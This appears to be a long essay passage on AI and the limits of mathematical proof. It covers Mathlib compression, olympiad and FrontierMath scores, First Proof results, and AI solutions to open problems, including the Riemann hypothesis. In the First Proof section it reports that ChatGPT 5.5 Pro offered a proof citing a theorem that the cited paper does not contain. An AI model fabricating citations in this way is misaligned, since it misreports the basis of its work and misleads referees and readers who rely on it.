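Aksenov and colleagues measured this in an October 2025 version of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, with over 460,000 entries. For each entry, they measured the written length, the unfolded length (after replacing every reference with what it refers to), and the depth (the number of layers to unfold). Entries at all depths had similar written lengths, typically 50 to 120 words and symbols. Their unfolded lengths roughly doubled with each layer, and the deepest entries had about 300 layers. The longest when unfolded, a theorem in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. Barkeshli and colleagues put its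 written length at about 600 lines.

The figure of 10¹⁰⁴ exaggerates what abstraction achieves, because it counts a lemma again every time another proof uses it. Even the simplest formal proof can reuse an earlier line any number of times. The shortest proof without Mathlib's definitions would surely have far fewer than 10¹⁰⁴ terms, though nobody knows how many. Still, no mathematician could have found or followed the theorem without those definitions.

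Suppose that each new layer of abstraction takes the same time to find and doubles the unfolded length of the proofs a reasoner can find. A reasoner who would have built 10 layers builds 10,000 if given a thousand times as long, and the unfolded length goes from about a thousand times the original to about 10³⁰¹⁰ times. In the search model without abstraction, the same extra time added 72 steps.

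This calculation overstates the gain. Every new definition raises b by giving the reasoner another thing to try, and someone has to remember it. Barkeshli and colleagues guess that the time needed to find an abstraction grows exponentially with its size and in proportion to the amount of mathematics it must be compared with. Nesting avoids the exponential growth because each layer can be small, but it doesn't guarantee that another useful layer exists.

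### Theorems that do not compress

Aksenov and colleagues argue that most provable statements have no useful layers. Their example is a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. With 300 variables, a truth table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. Some formulas have a pattern that allows a shortcut, but for typical ones, most experts believe that every proof is exponentially long, so that one can do little better than go through the cases.

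Aksenov and colleagues say that radically shorter proofs would contradict the assumption that P ≠ NP. Strictly, the argument needs a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, which says that no proof system has short proofs for all such formulas. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) notes that this conjecture would imply P ≠ NP. It covers only the hardest formulas, so the claim about typical ones requires a further assumption. As an example of how little is known here, Barkeshli and colleagues mention that, for textbook propositional logic, it is still open whether allowing abbreviations ever shortens proofs by more than a polynomial amount.

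A simple model explains why some mathematics might compress and most might not. If the order of symbols doesn't matter, a string is just a count of each symbol, and names for ten, a hundred and a thousand copies are enough to shorten long strings enormously. If order matters, the number of strings grows exponentially with length, and Aksenov and colleagues prove that a modest set of abbreviations cannot shorten all of them by more than a constant factor. Because Mathlib's lengths and depths fit the first kind of string much better, they conclude that the mathematics people do is a small, compressible part of everything provable.

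Mathlib contains only theorems that people managed to prove and chose to formalise, so it would look compressible even if most of the theorems worth having were not. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the same doubt, asking whether people simply find the proofs that are easy to find. In the incompressible part of mathematics, a better reasoner gains almost nothing, because everyone has to go through the cases. Barkeshli and colleagues expect even AI agents a billion times faster than people to have to keep to the compressible part.

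### Two very long proofs in Lean

AI systems had to handle unusually long proofs in 2026, when two companies translated famous human proofs into Lean. In September, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. The Lean proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. These average about 440 lines each, so each piece was short enough for an agent to work on by itself.

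Keeping track of the pieces was harder. In early attempts, the agents soon lost sight of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, helped build. The platform keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which, and stores each statement separately from its proof. This abstraction lets an agent use a theorem without reading how another agent proved it.

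Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. In the search model, Wiles and his successors had already found the intermediate steps, and the agents had to fill the gaps between them. Filling 29,500 gaps without a mistake takes real ability, but a different one from finding the steps, which took mathematicians over 350 years.

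The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the simple groups are the ones that all other finite groups are built from. The proof that their list is complete fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalized the whole proof in Lean in 24 days. The formal proof has 43.1 million lines.

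This kind of work has progressed very fast. Fifteen people took six years to formalise one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three later ones between January and August 2026, according to a report in a Chinese science newspaper (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). The longest chain of dependencies in the team's work had 458 layers.

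The agents in Axiom's project could not simply copy the published proofs. Most of the errors they exposed were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem, and their formal proof takes a different route.

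## What do olympiad and benchmark scores say about how much room is left?

The usual way to compare reasoners who accept the same axioms is to give them the same problems and a time limit. Most test setters choose problems that somebody has already solved, because otherwise they could not mark the answers. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems reached or nearly reached full marks on several well-known mathematics tests of this kind. Either these systems are running out of mathematics to get better at, or the tests are too easy to show how much room for improvement is left.

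### Full marks at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. About half the contestants win a medal, and the medal cutoffs change with the difficulty of the problems. In 2025 the gold cutoff was 35 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Tomorrow's World Today. In 2026 the bronze cutoff was 16, judging by the New Zealand scores in *2026 IMO Results* (2026). New Zealand came 57th of 117 countries, and its six students scored between 9 and 25.

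The hardest problem these students faced in 2025 concerns a square grid with 2,025 squares on each side. The task is to lay as few rectangular tiles as possible on the grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but there are better arrangements. On a 4 × 4 grid, for example, the diagonal takes six tiles, but five are enough: a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four 1 × 2 tiles around it like a pinwheel. A larger version of the same idea reduces 4,048 to 2,112, and contestants must then prove that no arrangement uses fewer. The programmer Simon Willison noted that only six contestants got full marks for this problem and only 55 others got any points.

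In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They worked in formal proof, AlphaProof in Lean, so people had to translate the problems for them first. They took two to three days, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary prose, within the students' time limits. Both scored 35, solving everything except the tiling problem. The IMO's president, quoted by Dawn (2025), said the graders found most of Google's solutions easy to follow. Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, solved the same five problems in Lean.

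In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. The Standard reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu, whose system is a large language model, said that no human had intervened and that the IMO's organisers had graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models in a less formal test, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored the full 42 marks.

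### FrontierMath and its fourth tier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, began building a harder test called FrontierMath in 2024. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Scientific American recounts that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the questions by April 2025, so Epoch started on a fourth tier. It invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium and asked each to bring a problem that tests a technique from their own research.

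In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so marking takes little work. But the method only works for questions with a definite answer to compute, and a model can get the point with an argument that has gaps.

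When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, o4-mini led with 6.3%, and most other leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). o4-mini's score amounts to three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. GPT-5 Pro later solved six in one run, and by spring 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%. In September, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems.

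The total fell from 48 to 41 because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In the corrected version of 12 June 2026, it fixed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. Before that, a perfect solver could have lost up to 19 of the 50 points to errors in the test, so the highest achievable score may have been well below 100%. Part of the rise in scores since the spring therefore comes from corrections to the test. The corrected version still separates the models somewhat. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 73.2% and Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8%.

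OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others.

### Thirty-two tries by one model

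FrontierMath has also produced some evidence on whether extra attempts can make up for a weaker reasoner. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 up to 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and counted the problems it solved at least once.

| Attempts | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
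| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling helped less than the one before. Burnham then gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none. By the following spring, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Pro models use more compute per attempt. Still, it fits the search model of Barkeshli and colleagues, in which better judgement helps more than extra time.

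Burnham also pooled the runs of every model Epoch had tested. Together the models had solved 57% of the problems, and he guessed that they would stay below 70% however many times they were run. He allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but Epoch later reviewed them and corrected or removed 128 of the 300 in these tiers. So some of the problems that seemed out of reach probably had no correct answer on file.

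### First Proof

The olympiad and FrontierMath problems were written as test questions. First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, instead uses statements that came up in mathematicians' own research, often as steps towards something larger. The contributors have proved these statements but not yet published the proofs, so a model cannot look them up.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could try the ten problems for a week, and AI models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them.

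*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules for the second round. The organisers ran four systems themselves, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Thirty specialists reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. The contributors' own proofs had to fit on eight pages. One contributor estimated that a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the field would need two or three weeks for his problem.

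For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six or seven. It comes from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich and is a harness, software that calls AI models many times and has them check one another's work. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mostly relies on, passed four or five by itself. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives ranges because some solutions were borderline.

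The quality of the solutions varied widely. One system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered a proof of that one that cited a theorem equivalent to the problem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem.

For the third round, in October, the organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and gave negative marks for wrong solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven for $36. Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system, though only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

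Ten problems are too few to establish the rise from seven to nine as a trend. A system with a 70% chance on each problem would get nine or more right about 15% of the time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. A mathematician's essay, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to researchers, but says it has not run long enough to extrapolate from.

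### What a full score leaves open

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Every fixed test has a maximum score, so a good enough reasoner will saturate it whether or not the subject has any room left. For example, a strong reasoner would get full marks on an easy number theory test, just as it would on an easy test about noughts and crosses, even though number theory has much harder problems.

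In July, Kimi K3 tied with three other models on 42 points in Das's test. In October, a harness built on it entered First Proof, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025. The olympiad scores distinguished between students but didn't show the gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest systems.

Olympiad problems hide such differences because the organisers choose problems that a gifted teenager can solve and write up in the time allowed, which averages an hour and a half per problem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that contest problems also draw on a very constrained set of techniques, while in research anything may turn out to be useful.

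A limit on proof length can also hide large differences in ability. If no problem in a test needs a proof of more than 290 steps, a reasoner who can go no further than that and one who could find proofs of nearly 2,800 steps in the same time both get full marks.

FrontierMath and First Proof allow harder problems, but somebody must still have solved each one before the test, so their ceiling is set by what people already know. First Proof also has a page limit, and before the second round its organisers tried the candidate problems on several AI models, which solved none of the ten finally chosen. Because the organisers avoided problems that were easy for the models, the score of seven out of ten doesn't estimate how much of a mathematician's daily work AI can do.

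None of these tests covers the invention of definitions, which is the main way to avoid very long proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) suggests several ways to make tests last longer, such as using much longer tasks or answers that are harder to grade. It also suggests asking for things that no human can yet do, and Epoch has collected unsolved problems for this purpose. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on 68 of them, shortly before its near-perfect score on Tier 4 was announced.

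### How fast the scores rose

The scores are much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how much room is left. At the IMO, AI systems went from 28 points to 42 in two years. Over the same period they went from computing for days on problems translated by hand to writing solutions in prose within a time limit. In 2026 most of the range of human scores lay below the 28 points AI reached in 2024, and all six of New Zealand's students scored below it. On Tier 4 the best score rose from 3 problems out of 48 to 40 out of 41 in fourteen months. Those problems come from so many fields that few people could attempt more than a handful, so no single mathematician is a natural yardstick. A model that solves nearly all of them has matched dozens of specialists, each on a question from their own area.

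This speed may not carry over to the rest of mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Companies can train models on problems with checkable answers, and those are also the easiest problems to put in a test.

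Forecasters mostly expected slower progress. In a public bet recorded in 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach IMO gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Quanta Magazine reported that even in 2025, few mathematicians had expected the systems to get that good so quickly. In January 2026 Litt said the hardest problems AI could solve were about as hard as a contest problem, which a strong student might do in a couple of hours. By June the First Proof referees were accepting AI solutions to problems from current research.

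Epoch came closer by extending the trend in its own data. In October 2025 it projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached only 50% by the spring, though on the version of the benchmark that contained errors. That spring, the makers of FrontierMath expected models to saturate it within a year or two, according to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. GPT-6 Astra had saturated Tier 4, the hardest part, by September.

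## What do AI solutions to open problems say about how much room is left?

An open problem, unlike a contest or benchmark question, has no known answer, so an AI system that solves one has done something no mathematician had managed. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

### From Erdős to Poincaré

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems when he died in 1996. Some are central to their fields, and hardly anyone had worked on some of the others. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how quickly these problems have been solved. Its August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, found a sharp rise in solutions credited to AI in 2026, though the figures rely on approximate dates.

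The first major result was on the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each inner point has four others at distance 1. If we shrink the grid until one unit equals √65 spacings, each inner point has sixteen, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By replacing 65 with numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A month earlier, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one on his list of the ten most important.

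More conjectures were disproved in July. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send points to other points. If such a map satisfies a certain condition on its derivatives, one can undo it near every point, and the conjecture was that one can then undo it everywhere. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that satisfies the condition but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone can check this with a short calculation. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists two more refutations from the last days of the month, one of a 30-year-old conjecture about routing goods through a network and one of James Clerk Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture about the number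 of points where the forces from fixed electric charges can cancel out.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of its model Astra. Each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its normal prices (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then wrote up the solutions with the model's help, and the model translated them into formal proofs.

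OpenAI's results on 372 problems followed on 6 October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. In finite-dimensional complex space of dimension two or more, every linear operator (a rule such as a rotation or a stretch) sends some line into itself. The problem asks whether every operator on infinite-dimensional Hilbert space sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. An internal Claude model built an operator with no such subspace. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), the paper is five pages long and a formal version has passed proof checkers.

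Two days later OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof.

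### The October release

The release of 6 October is especially useful as evidence because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. It gave the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published 722 papers on 372 of them. So the model made some progress on about 9% of the problems, including Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers.

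According to Leech and colleagues' breakdown, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234, which is 6% of all the problems it tried. The model solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are in the set.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. That excludes the problems the model did not solve. If each of those cost as much, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Even $11,000 is much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

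About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. By 10 October nobody had confirmed this for the release as a whole. Mathematicians have to check the other proofs by reading them. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 more within a day. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for new research, and three withdrawals hardly affect the total.

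Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Most of the October results are general proofs, which have to cover every case. The best-known results from May to July were all refutations, which on their own could have suggested that AI systems were mainly good at finding counterexamples.

The result that most surprised number theorists was about the zeta function. Mathematicians define it as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extend it to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The function's zeros, the values of s where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood ones, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

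Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip that narrows with height. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. There are about 1.84 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring some smaller factors, the OpenAI result limits the error in the standard formula for this count to about 10²¹. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the limit to about 10¹², making the first nine or so digits certain.

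This "quasi-Riemann" result has a Lean proof. OpenAI did not get it with the usual single prompt, so it probably cost much more than the average. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

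### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Only 45 days later, on 20 November, Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal Claude models. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof was unusually presented as a four-page note and a library of Lean code instead of a paper.

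The library has 17 million lines, 4 million more than the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. No person could check that much code by reading it, so confidence in it depended on how well machines could check it.

Kevin Buzzard had published four tests for AI-generated Lean proofs just eight days earlier. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passes all of them:

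- The formal statement is correct. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported doing this successfully and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves the right statement. Volunteers wrote the statement out in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem at the end of the library. This rules out a changed definition hidden somewhere in the 17 million lines.
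- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last test guards against mistakes in Lean itself. Lean's official checker has had at least one such flaw, which its developers fixed within four hours, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). A checker called nanoda went through the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof has to assume set theory, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

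Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that all 175,187 modules of the library compile without errors and that its five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. This means Alpöge and Claude did not add an axiom to make the proof easier.

So the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone knows why. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. People disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone understands it, and DeMillo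 and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, even call the October release pollution.

### Solved out of how many?

A list of successes could look impressive only because people tried a huge number of problems and announced the few they solved. The number of successes is much more informative when reported with the number of problems tried.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and reports that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Those 34 years are 68 times as long as six months, so the rate rose by a factor of at least 68.

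An older study points to a similar factor. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, checked them again in 2020, and found that about half of notable conjectures are answered within 100 years. At that pace, about two in a set of 100 open conjectures should be answered every three years. AI Impacts warns that its data are probably biased because people remember some conjectures better than others, but no plausible bias explains 32 answers in six months.

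The count includes solutions by AI systems alone and by people who used AI heavily. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This weakens the idea that AI is only good at refuting conjectures.

METR instead looked at lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up years before. By August, AI had helped to solve three of them. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from the list of 18 that Stephen Smale published in 1998. The other two were on Ben Green's list of 100. Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a question about sieves, and OpenAI's Astra solved half of the final problem by constructing an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate. People had solved 13 of the problems on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, so about two a year was already normal. On a list of 78 problems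 in computational geometry, AI had solved none, and only four solutions of any kind had appeared since 2010.

METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, which was fair in August. The same exercise would give quite different results now. The Riemann hypothesis alone appears on Smale's list, David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the list of seven Millennium Prize Problems from 2000.

Epoch AI also maintains a set of unsolved problems as part of FrontierMath. According to its *About FrontierMath* page, mathematicians sort the problems by significance, because one example of AI doing important research does not show how often it can. One problem in the top class, "breakthrough", asks for an algorithm that determines whether any given knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself just once. Epoch AI credits AI with a solution only if the core ideas clearly came from it. It refused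 credit in one case where a human author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. The set has had 50 problems since 31 July. According to an August comment on Understanding AI, AI had solved three, mostly from among the less interesting ones.

| Problems | Number | Solved | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's unsolved set | 50 | 3 (6%) | August 2026 |
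| FrontierMath Erdős, by GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 (3%) | September 2026 |
| Problems OpenAI gave its internal model | about 4,000 | about 234 fully (6%) | October 2026 |
| djbinder's most-discussed problems, by anyone | 100 | 32 (32%) | December 2026 |

The first three rows agree surprisingly well, although the problems and the models differ. AI systems given a fixed set of open problems solve about one in twenty. The rate in the last row is several times higher, probably for more than one reason. That row is the most recent, and it covers six months of work by everybody, including work with the laboratories' strongest unreleased models. A famous problem also gets far more attempts than the 3,000th item on OpenAI's list.

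Even so, 32% is far below what some people expected. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that about 99% of current questions would have answers by the end of the year.

### What has held out

Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still unsettled in late November, according to a Yam News (2026) report:

- P versus NP, about whether finding a solution can be much harder than checking one.
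- The Hodge conjecture, about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it.
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which would let mathematicians read off how many fractional points an elliptic curve has, in a suitable sense, from a function related to the zeta function.
- The "mass gap", which is half of the problem on Yang–Mills theory. It asks for a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

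OpenAI has published partial results on the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. In October it also settled the other half of the Yang–Mills problem by proving that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The five experts who examined that proof, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), accepted it but said it did not properly credit the human work it builds on.

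A problem that AI has failed to solve for a few months may still be solved soon. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said its model had tried the Millennium problems, among others, without success. At that time, the only Millennium problem that had been solved was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. By 22 November, 新智元 also counted as solved the Riemann hypothesis and the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

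P versus NP may be harder, because theorists have proved that several kinds of argument cannot settle it. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied programs that can all consult the same oracle, which answers certain questions in a single step. They showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. An argument that works regardless of the oracle, as many standard arguments do, therefore cannot settle the question. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich ruled out another large family of arguments, assuming that a certain kind of secure cryptography exists. A proof that P differs from NP must therefore avoid most known methods.

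AI has also made less difference in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. One elliptic curve is y² = x³ − 2, which contains the point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. Adding this point to itself by the usual rule for such curves gives (129/100, −383/1000), and adding (3, 5) repeatedly gives infinitely many points with fractional coordinates. All the fractional points on this curve come from (3, 5) in this way, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

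Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) treats this as a case where AI has not yet brought a new idea, because the searches used a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. Even so, the record rose by three in about three months, after rising by one in the previous twenty years.

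Nobody knows whether there is a limit to the ranks of elliptic curves. If there isn't, there will always be a higher record to find. But Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood gave a heuristic argument in 2016 that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. If they are right, there is a highest rank, and even a perfect searcher could not find a curve that exceeds it.

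### Much room above, or problems within easy reach?

One could conclude from these results that a better reasoner can prove far more than mathematicians have. The short proofs are the best evidence for this. Experts worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades and missed a five-page solution. In the search model of Barkeshli and colleagues, the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with its length, so people should find short proofs first. If mathematicians missed some of these on problems they cared about, they must have missed many more elsewhere. The October results also suggest that much room is left, because an answer that cost a few hundred dollars of computing cannot have been near the limit for a laboratory that can spend thousands of times as much.

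The other conclusion is that the solved problems happened to be just within reach of existing methods. Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts. A favourite trick of his replaces one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods). He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert took it further. Two of the October solutions rely on that trick and those papers, although Sauer says the two problems could not be farther apart.

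Other results also build on existing work. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the quasi-Riemann result introduces a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI's proof about equations in fractions follows a strategy that Thanases Pheidas published in 2000. The release also settles a question about how small Kakeya sets, which contain a needle pointing in every direction, can be in four dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that Hong Wang received a Fields Medal in July largely for answering the three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl. P versus NP, for which the known methods provably fail, is still open.

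Although the methods were known, Sauer himself called the two solutions deeply creative, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find clever new ideas throughout the release. A method may be known to twenty specialists but to nobody working on the problem it would solve. If mathematics has 10,000 such methods, they form about 50 million pairs, and people can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. A model that has read all the papers can try combinations that no single person would think of. Finding the right one is a real advance in ability, even if both methods are old.

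Both conclusions can therefore be partly true. People had left a great many combinations of known methods untried, which gave better reasoners a lot of room. We don't know whether that room is running out. If it is, each new model should solve a smaller share of the problems the last one left unsolved. The share should stay about the same if plenty of untried combinations remain, or if new results keep leading to new methods.

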